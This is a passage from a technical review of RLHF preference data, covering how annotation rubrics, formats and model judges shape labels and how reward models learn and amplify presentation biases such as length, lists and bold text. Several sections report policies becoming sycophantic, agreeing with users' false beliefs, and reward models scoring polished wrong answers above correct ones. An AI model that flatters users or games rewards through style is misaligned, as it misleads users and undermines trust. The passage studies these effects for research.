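| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | Two peaks, near −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two peaks, near −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One peak, near 0 | 1.70 |
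| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One peak, near 0 | 1.72 |

Neither explanation is enough by itself. The code labels and the HelpSteer2 labels share a vendor and a source of prompts, but their distributions have different shapes. HelpSteer3 used different models to write the answers, which could have produced larger differences in quality, but the multilingual answers came from those models too. Several causes probably combined, and Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between the two projects.

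The scaled loss that Wang and colleagues use gives "better" twice the weight of "slightly better". If one vendor's annotators say "better" where another's would say "slightly better", the first group's preferences, including those about presentation, count twice as much in training.

### Scores and choices

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people judge the same answers in two task formats. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with two annotators per pair. In one task, annotators scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or declared a tie, and said how large the difference was. They did the two tasks at different times, with the pairs in a different order. The researchers left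 "quality" undefined so that annotators could interpret it for themselves.

Annotators agreed with each other about as much when scoring answers as when choosing between them, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, so the study doesn't support the common belief that choices are more reliable. But individual annotators often gave different labels in the two formats. When the researchers converted each person's scores into choices, 60% matched the choices that person actually made. In another 28% of cases, the person had a preference in one format and a tie in the other, and in 12% they preferred opposite answers. The format also affected which pairs people disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the pairs with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other.

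Some labels would have changed even if the format had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated the same task made the same choice only 68.0% of the time. The two studies differ too much to subtract one rate of change from the other, but ordinary inconsistency could explain most of the changes that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. To isolate the effect of the format, they would have needed a group that did the same task twice.

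The task format may also make little difference to the reward model. HelpSteer2 annotators scored both answers and then chose between them, and Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label. The best model trained only on helpfulness scores got 93.0% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The best trained only on choices got 92.7%, and one trained on scores and then on choices got 93.7%. However, the annotators chose just after scoring, which probably kept the two kinds of label similar. RewardBench is also a poor test of presentation. Wang and colleagues later stopped using it, partly because its correct and incorrect maths answers displayed the final result differently, so a reward model could pick the right one by its formatting.

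*JudgmentBench* provides better evidence about length. For 30 legal tasks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality. Then 51 lawyers judged the documents, scoring them with a detailed rubric for some tasks and choosing between pairs for others. The lawyers' choices favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

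But the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the choices would have favoured the better document about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubric scores did.

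This isn't all style bias, because a longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and length may have influenced the rubric scores too. The rubrics may also have been too coarse for these documents. When the researchers compared documents of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the results were ties.

Experiments on models that judge answers support the same conclusion. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), assertive or wordy phrasing swayed models more when they chose between two answers than when they scored each answer separately. This may be because differences in length or tone are easier to notice when the answers are side by side. A developer worried about length could therefore collect separate scores, if the criteria are fine enough to distinguish the answers.

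### Written guidance and tools for checking

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much help annotators need. They had the same annotators label three sets of existing preference pairs, with more support for some sets than for others, and trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
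|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Written guidance for each pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the guidance for each pair. The guidance described the type of task, how objective and controversial the judgement was, and what the user probably wanted. It also gave criteria for choosing between the two answers. Under the full protocol, annotators also had rules for each type of task. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves.

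The three sets contained different pairs, but Liu and colleagues matched them by task type, objectivity and controversy. Before the annotators labelled the sets, reward models trained on them scored within 0.6 points of each other. Differences between the pairs could therefore explain most of the 0.7 points gained from written guidance, but not the further 2.1 points gained from the full protocol.

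This fits the evidence that annotators often miss errors, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the additional rules. Liu and colleagues also don't report how each set of labels affected the reward model's response to style. Annotators who consult AI assistants could also adopt those assistants' preferences in presentation.

### Models as annotators

Developers can cheaply have a language model judge the same answers under many sets of instructions. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct six prompts for judging answers to the same requests. The study then used DPO to train an assistant on each set of labels, with the same number of pairs each time.

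| How the model judged answers | Assistant's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Scored one answer at a time, with no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Compared two answers, with no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Compared two, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Compared two and explained its judgement | 41.75 |
| Compared two, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Compared two, with detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.33 |

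All six sets of labels raised the assistant's score from its starting value of 34.03. Switching from single scores to comparisons made more difference than adding guidelines. He et al. think that showing the model two answers at once may have overloaded it, and that detailed checklists restricted its judgement.

The results on individual benchmarks suggest another explanation for the harm from detailed guidelines. On the three of the five benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, the average fell from 41.9 with general guidelines to 40.1 with detailed ones. On the two that check answers automatically, it rose from 40.3 to 40.7. The detailed guidelines may therefore have changed the assistant's answers in ways that model judges score lower, without making them less accurate. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

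*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) varied how finely a rubric divides the criteria, which examples it gives and how the scores are combined. It measured how closely models' ratings matched people's, not the effect on a reward model.

Models also can't stand in for people on questions of taste. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the models preferred it 73–97% of the time. A rubric that corrects a model's strong preference for Markdown might have little effect on people, whose preference was weaker. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may differ.

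Soumik also had the models use a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and a repeat judgement with the answers in reverse order raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. Much of that gain may have come from the other two changes rather than the rubric.

### Changing only the question

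The cleanest experiment with people used routes on a map instead of written answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then randomly assigned people to three groups of nine. The groups compared the same pairs of partial routes but answered different questions:

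- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The answers can differ because a vehicle may collect coins while moving away from its destination. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices slightly but statistically significantly towards routes that had earned more points so far. Asking about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned reward functions from the choices. These reward functions led to near-perfect play more often with either specific question than with the neutral one, provided that the learning method assumed the kind of preference the question encouraged.

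Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question was meant to make people consider a route's expected result, but it shifted their choices significantly towards routes that showed good decisions.

Training had a stronger effect than wording. When the researchers taught people to calculate either the points earned so far or the quality of the decisions, their choices followed the standard they were taught much more closely. In a new game, only the training on points still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating decision quality was too tiring. A simple rule such as "correctness first" may likewise carry over to unfamiliar requests better than a complicated set of exceptions, though nobody has tested this with written answers.

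The experiment shows that wording alone can change both the labels and the reward learned from them, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly a rubric would affect annotators' choices. The groups were small, and participants knew exactly what everything in the game was worth, whereas annotators have no such score for a clear paragraph or a wrong date.

### The missing experiment

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), his textbook, Lambert lists as an open question how ordinary comparisons would differ from more detailed feedback on the same data. The existing comparisons each leave out part of what is needed to answer it:

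| Comparison | Same answers under each condition? | Main obstacle to isolating the rubric | Trained on each set of labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's two priority orders | No | Different prompts and answers | No |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 agreement | Not reported | Stricter quality control | No |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Yes | Format changed, not the rubric | No |
| *JudgmentBench* | Same tasks, varying versions | Format and criteria changed together | No |
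| Liu and colleagues | No, but matched sets | New tools as well as guidance | Yes, reward models |
| He and colleagues | Same requests | A model did the labelling | Yes, assistants |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Yes | Routes instead of text | Yes, reward functions |

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to different guidelines and have every group judge the same pairs. One group could be told to make an overall judgement, another to put correctness first, and a third to ignore presentation. Everything else, including pay, time limits, tools and the labelling screen, would stay the same.

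Some pairs should set an accurate but plain answer against a polished one with a planted error. Others should present the same content in two layouts. Half the annotators in each group could receive a reference answer, to help distinguish errors that annotators miss from errors they notice but tolerate. Some annotators should also judge the same pairs again under the same guidelines a few days later. Otherwise, ordinary inconsistency could be mistaken for an effect of the rubric.

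Suppose annotators choose the polished but wrong answer 60% of the time under one set of guidelines and 55% under another. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 1,500 independent judgements for each set of guidelines, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Training reward models would take more data, but the HelpSteer2 preference set had fewer than 7,000 training pairs. Labelling that many pairs with three annotators per pair under each of three sets of guidelines would take about 60,000 judgements, roughly half the minimum for HelpSteer3.

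The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same language model and repeating the training several times to measure random variation. They should compare the results with disputed pairs removed, as is usual, and with them kept, since different rubrics may produce different disputes. They would mainly measure how much a better layout raises each model's score and how much a factual error lowers it, using answers that were not in the training data.

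## How reward models learn presentation and training amplifies it

A slight preference for bullet points among annotators can lead the trained assistant to use them almost constantly. The reward model gives responses with bullet points a small bonus, and the policy can get that bonus on almost every prompt. The formulas used in RLHF predict this, and experiments on formatting and length have found the same effect. Reward models also learn to reward some features that people dislike when they see them in isolation.

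### From a preference to a reward

In an invented example, annotators compare many pairs of equally good answers, one with bullet points and one in plain paragraphs. They choose the bulleted answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward that fits these choices is the logarithm of the odds:

r(bullets) − r(paragraphs) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

In the same way, a difference in content that wins 80% of otherwise equal pairs adds ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to an answer's score, more than three times as much as bullet points. But suppose that bold text, a friendly opening and a closing summary each add as much as bullets. An answer with all four features gains 1.62, so it scores higher than an answer that has the better content but none of the features. The formula predicts that annotators would choose the answer with worse content 56% of the time.

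This assumes that the features work independently and that their effects add up, which may not be true of real preferences. For example, someone who likes a bulleted list may not care whether it also has bold text, and an answer with all four features might look overdone. A reward model can learn such exceptions only if the labels contain enough examples of them.

A reward model also gives the same answer the same score every time. If it learned the annotators' preference for bullets perfectly, it would score the bulleted answer higher in all of these pairs, even though annotators chose that answer in only 60% of them. The 60% would affect only the size of the gap between the two scores.

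### From a reward to a habit

During training, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the solution, which researchers in physics and control theory knew long before anyone applied it to language models:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Here π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives an answer, π is the probability after training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Comparing two answers to the same prompt gives a simpler form:

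new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. If the starting model uses bullets in 20% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 4. They rise to about 14 to 1, so the trained policy uses bullets about 94% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of bullets multiplied by | Share of answers with bullets, starting from 20% |
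|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

The annotators chose plain paragraphs 40% of the time, but users would now get them in only 6% of answers. The policy receives more reward by nearly always using the higher-scoring format than by matching the mix of formats that annotators chose.

These figures assume that training continues until the policy reaches the best possible balance of reward and penalty, but real training usually stops well short of that. At the β of 0.01 that NVIDIA used with its HelpSteer3 reward models, the formula would multiply the odds by more than 10^17, which is only a theoretical limit.

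Exact optimisation would amplify good content even more. A reward difference of 1.39 multiplies the odds by about a million, so a correct answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts would appear about half the time. But the training algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, and the policy would almost never write that one. Bullets already appear in one answer in five, so training can reinforce them immediately. Presentation may therefore change faster than content, even if the reward model gives content more weight.

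The example also treats all bulleted answers as equally good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study answers that agree with a user's false belief, but their formulas apply to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Under weak training, the feature becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Under strong training, the change depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

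Suppose that 80% of the bulleted answers to a prompt are neat and beat plain paragraphs 60% of the time, while the other 20% are choppy and win only 10% of the time. The average reward for bullets is then 0.11 lower than for paragraphs, and very weak training would make bullets slightly rarer. With β = 0.1, however, the policy would stop producing the choppy answers and use neat bullets about 92% of the time. Annotators who severely penalize bad lists can therefore improve the lists a policy writes without reducing how often it writes them.

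Shapira and colleagues tested whether the difference in reward between answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it predicts which kind a policy will give. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

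Agreeing with a false claim is a fault of content as well as tone, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for the effect of presentation. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that agreement bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, but the researchers didn't test the idea.

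### How a formatting preference spreads

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting preferences from the labels into reward models and then into policies. Their human labels were Arena votes, in which the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Preferred answers were also more likely to contain exclamation marks (18.5% against 15.8%). The length gap was larger when GPT-4 judged answers for the AlpacaEval benchmark, with averages of 325 and 239 words. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, a preference the researchers did not find among the human voters.

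These averages don't control for the quality of the answers. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues therefore took 200 answers that contained it, removed only that feature, and had several models judge the two versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model favoured the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
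|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |

All four favoured bold text, but the three reward models differed widely on lists and emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. The percentages measure how consistently a model favoured a feature, not how much reward the feature added, so a model that gave a tiny bonus for bold text on every answer would score 100%.

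Formatting could also reverse a judgement about content. In one example, two answers gave the correct length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the one with the more rigorous working until the researchers put the other answer's headings and key terms in bold.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, removed every pair that contained the feature they were testing, and added a few pairs in which the answer with the feature always won.

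| Share of biased pairs added | Favours bold | Favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, which was probably enough because nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. The responses in each added pair also differed only in the feature, so the reward model could fit these pairs only by rewarding it. In ordinary labels, responses with bullets sometimes lose, and they usually differ from the other response in other ways too. The experiment shows how easily a reward model learns an uncontested preference, but it doesn't show how much harm 500 biased labels would do in a normal dataset.

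The researchers then used these reward models to train policies. After training with DPO at a β of 0.1, the policy used more bold text and lists than the starting model, which already used plenty of both, even when the reward model had been trained on no added pairs. Bias increased further when the policy trained repeatedly on its own new answers. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy was about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and later rounds increased the bias. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses the policy's new answers, had a similar effect. Each round gives the policy more well-formatted answers to learn from, whereas a fixed set of answers limits how biased it can become.

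### How much of the reward is length?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for most of RLHF's apparent improvement on two of three datasets. They trained reward models and policies based on Llama-7B, a small model by later standards.

| Dataset and source of labels | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Correlation between length and reward | Average length before → after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
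|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack, upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, machine-made labels | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, rewards hardly rose within bands, so almost all of the increase came from longer answers.

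The annotators' preference for length was weakest on WebGPT, yet length correlated most strongly with reward there. A high correlation means that length explains much of the difference between rewards, which can happen because the reward model has learned little else. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of the choices it hadn't seen, not far above the 55.7% it would get by always picking the longer answer.

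Singhal and colleagues found a possible cause of this length bias in how training progressed. For most pairs, the reward model barely distinguished the two answers. It was confident about only a few, and in most of those it favoured the longer answer. Its confident mistakes also usually favoured the longer answer. The model may therefore have learned from a small number of easy pairs to favour length everywhere.

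The researchers also trained policies with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a chosen target. These policies beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, almost the same as the 58%, 58% and 63% achieved with ordinary reward models. The judges were language models, and a bias towards longer answers may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target.

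### Correctness against style

A good reward model should give a correct answer the higher score even when the wrong one is longer and better formatted. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark to test this, with about 1,300 prompts covering chat, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For each prompt there is a better and a worse answer, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

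- **Easy:** The better answer is also longer or more formatted.
- **Normal:** Both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** The worse answer is longer or more formatted.

In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead. The correct answer, which said that it illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, an increase of 0.19, compared with the 0.01 difference between the correct and incorrect terms.

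In 2024, the reward model with the best average score got 89.0% of Easy comparisons right, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. On Hard comparisons it got only 28.4% right in maths and 30.7% in code, so it usually scored the wrong answer higher in those areas. A high Hard score isn't always a good sign. One model got 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy, which suggests that it simply gave plain answers higher scores.

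Newer reward models range from much better to no better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million carefully filtered pairs, and added pairs with corrected labels when training the strongest one. NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues trained theirs on different parts of HelpSteer3. For *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on an older open dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, as a baseline for testing a correction.

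| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average score in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| HelpSteer3, code only, 2025 | 94.0 | 82.1 | 52.2 |
| HelpSteer3, all English subsets, 2025 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only, 2025 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest, 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, strongest, 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
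| Baseline on older open data, 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

A reward model can improve its Hard score by giving less weight to style or by detecting errors better, because style is less likely to outweigh a larger reward for correctness. The strongest Skywork model probably did both. Its Normal score, where style can't help, is far higher than the 2024 model's. A rough calculation also suggests that style has less influence on its scores. If the difference in reward between better and worse answers follows a bell curve, and better style adds a fixed bonus, that bonus was worth about 0.7 standard deviations in the 2024 model and 0.2 in the new one.

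In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained an English and a multilingual reward model from the same language model with the same method, so the results show how much the training data matters. When both answers were short, both reward models chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When only the wrong answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The two sets of labels came from different vendors and covered different requests, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

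The reward model trained only on code had the highest Easy score and the lowest Hard score of the HelpSteer3 models. Wang and colleagues think the rubric's instructions about comments and coding style helped produce the high Easy score. If they are right, the rubric influenced the reward model, but code answers also differ from others in length and subject, which may have affected the score too.

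In NVIDIA's own tests, a policy trained with the English reward model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while one trained with the more style-resistant multilingual model scored 69.8. Language models judge that benchmark and may reward style themselves. But the English reward model was also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on JudgeBench, so its advantage may be partly real.

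Liu, Yao and colleagues found that reward models with higher Hard scores for chat produced policies that relied less on style. Those policies' scores fell less when a benchmark controlled for length and Markdown. This is encouraging, but they compared only four reward models.

### Inherited and added bias

A reward model inherits a bias when it accurately learns a preference that annotators have, such as a liking for bullet points. It adds bias when it rewards a feature that annotators don't care about, or rewards one more than they do. RM-Bench can't distinguish the two, because when a reward model scores a longer wrong answer above a correct one, a hurried annotator might have made the same choice.

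In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models judge the same pairs of answers. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that one version had more of a single feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They rewrote the other version too, to avoid comparing original writing with rewritten text. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. All four reward models had been trained on the same Skywork v0.2 data that Wang, Donoway and Murfet later used.

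The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, but the features differed greatly:

| Feature | Reward models compared with people | Likely source of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did; disagreed on roughly 15% | Mostly inherited |
| Sycophancy | Favoured it about as often as people or slightly less, but disagreed on about 40% of pairs | Unclear |
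| Length | Favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, with substantial disagreement | Partly added |
| Jargon | Favoured it much more often than people did; disagreed on more than half | Mostly added |
| Vagueness | Favoured it much more often than people did; disagreed on more than half | Mostly added |

For sycophancy, the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so matching averages can mislead.

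Comparing these rates can also exaggerate how much bias the reward model adds. A reward model that accurately learned a 60% preference would favour the feature every time, while the majority of three annotators would favour it only about 65% of the time. A higher rate in the reward model is therefore weak evidence of added bias by itself. The correlations are more convincing because they have opposite signs. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

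Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had list formatting, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time, so the reward models may have inherited this preference. When only one answer had jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. But people liked jargon less in the experiment, where it came with no extra expertise. The annotators may have chosen answers with jargon because they were more expert, and the reward model may have learned to reward the technical terms instead.

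If the reward model learned even this small preference for jargon (54.4%), fully optimised training with β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers containing jargon from 20% to 59%.

The experiment can't show exactly how much of the bias came from human annotators. As Wang and colleagues note, the Skywork data combine human labels with labels from models, so some of the bias that seems to come from annotators may come from the models' labels. The people who judged the test pairs were also not the original annotators. And making an answer vaguer nearly always removes useful detail, so people may have been objecting to its content.

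Other experiments suggest that reward models can add bias even when the labels look balanced. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from their datasets until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, though the reward models became less accurate. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Longer answers in that dataset may have shared some other feature that the reward model learned to score highly.

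Much of the added bias still seems to come from the data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured how strongly each training pair affected a reward model's results on RM-Bench, then changed the pairs' weights to reduce style bias. Weights calculated on one model also worked on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and partly on a model from another family. The same pairs therefore seem to produce similar biases in different models.

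A reward model can learn a bias from the data even when annotators judge well. Suppose annotators ignore length and always choose the more complete answer. If more complete answers are usually longer, annotators will still choose longer answers more often, and a reward model that measures completeness poorly may learn to reward length instead. Stricter guidelines wouldn't prevent this, because every label is already correct. The developer would need more pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete, a reward model that measures completeness better, or a correction for length in the reward.

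### Do current reward models still do this?

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five recent reward models and found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy. It also found two less familiar biases. Scores depended on the position of information or options, and on whether an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. A reward model that has learned to favour one assistant's typical style could pass on the whole style, including habits that no annotator considered separately.

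*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases, including preferences for longer answers, more paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. It measures these four with simple counts, such as the number of exclamation marks in an answer, so a useful feature counts the same as a pointless one, as in Arena's style control.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and on a new set of Arena votes. In each Arena pair, the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and has at least as much Markdown. The Arena set comes closer than RM-Bench to testing for added bias, because it compares the reward model's choice with a person's. However, it leaves out votes for the longer answer. If longer answers are usually better, even a reward model with no style bias would do worse on this set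 than on ordinary votes.

These tests cover only published reward models, and the leading companies' private ones could be better or worse. The strongest Skywork model resists length and Markdown well on RM-Bench despite being fairly small, but it was trained on an unusually large and carefully filtered dataset. A reward model trained on older open data can still do worse than chance when style and correctness conflict, as the 2026 baseline did. Reasoning before scoring doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the HelpSteer3 tests, NVIDIA's best grader that reasons before scoring got 75.9% on Hard, even after averaging 32 judgements of each answer, compared with 88.5% when the two answers had the same style.

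## Combining separate ratings into one reward

If annotators rate correctness and coherence separately, the developer can change how much each counts without collecting new labels. The simplest method is a weighted sum of the ratings. Developers can also try to remove the effect of style from the reward, or have a language model mark each answer against a checklist. None of these methods fully separates content from presentation. Removing the effect of length makes a reward model less accurate when the longer answer is better, and assistants trained on checklists have learned to write very long answers, even when some items reward clear or concise writing.

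### A weighted sum

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts the annotators' rating on each of the five scales, from 0 to 4, instead of outputting a single number. Unlike rewards fitted to choices between answers, these predictions are meant to be comparable across answers to different prompts.

To train assistants, they combined three of the five predictions:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

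Complexity and verbosity have no weight. Wang and colleagues think that having the model predict verbosity separately helps it to distinguish length from quality.

Suppose a rough but correct answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, and a polished but flawed one gets 3, 2 and 4:

- **Rough answer:** 0.65 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.05
- **Polished answer:** 0.65 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.35

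The answers are equally helpful and differ by two points on each of the other scales, so the polished answer could get the higher reward only if coherence had a larger weight than correctness.

With other ratings, the same weights can put presentation ahead of correctness. Two points of coherence are worth 0.9 and one point of correctness 0.8, so a much more coherent answer scores higher than a slightly more accurate one if they are equally helpful. Correctness has about 1.8 times the weight of coherence here. It would need more than four times the weight to always come first, as in the priority orders that some annotators follow, because coherence ratings can differ by four points.

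Coherence also matters more than its weight suggests, because it affects the helpfulness rating too. If a confusing layout lowers an answer's coherence and helpfulness ratings by one point each, the reward falls by 1.10. If an error lowers correctness and helpfulness by one point each, the reward falls by 1.45. Correctness still counts for more, but by a smaller ratio than the weights of 0.8 and 0.45 suggest.

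Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench prompts, so the weights don't measure how much readers value a tidy answer. The split between helpfulness and correctness is also hard to interpret, because annotators' ratings on the two scales are so closely correlated that moving some weight from one to the other would change few rankings.

Equal weights value coherence as highly as correctness, though they may look more neutral. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to rate answers on the same five qualities and measures quality as the plain average of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The rough and polished answers above would tie on that measure.

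### Assistants trained on the weighted sum

Wang and colleagues used the weighted score in two ways, both starting from the same Llama 3 70B model, which they had already trained on example conversations. In the first, they applied DPO to the human helpfulness ratings, then had the model write ten new answers to each prompt. They applied DPO again, with the answer that had the highest weighted score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. In the second, they used the weighted score as the reward in PPO.

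SteerLM 2.0 needs no weighted sum because the developer specifies a target for each rating. The targets tested were 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena Hard | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
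| DPO on helpfulness ratings | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 1,532 |
| Further DPO on the weighted score | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
| PPO on the weighted score | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 1,472 |

Answers stayed about the same length, which is encouraging because PPO had more than doubled their length in the earlier WebGPT experiment. But PPO lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true answers from common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model got worse at answering multiple-choice questions because the HelpSteer2 prompts contained too few of them.

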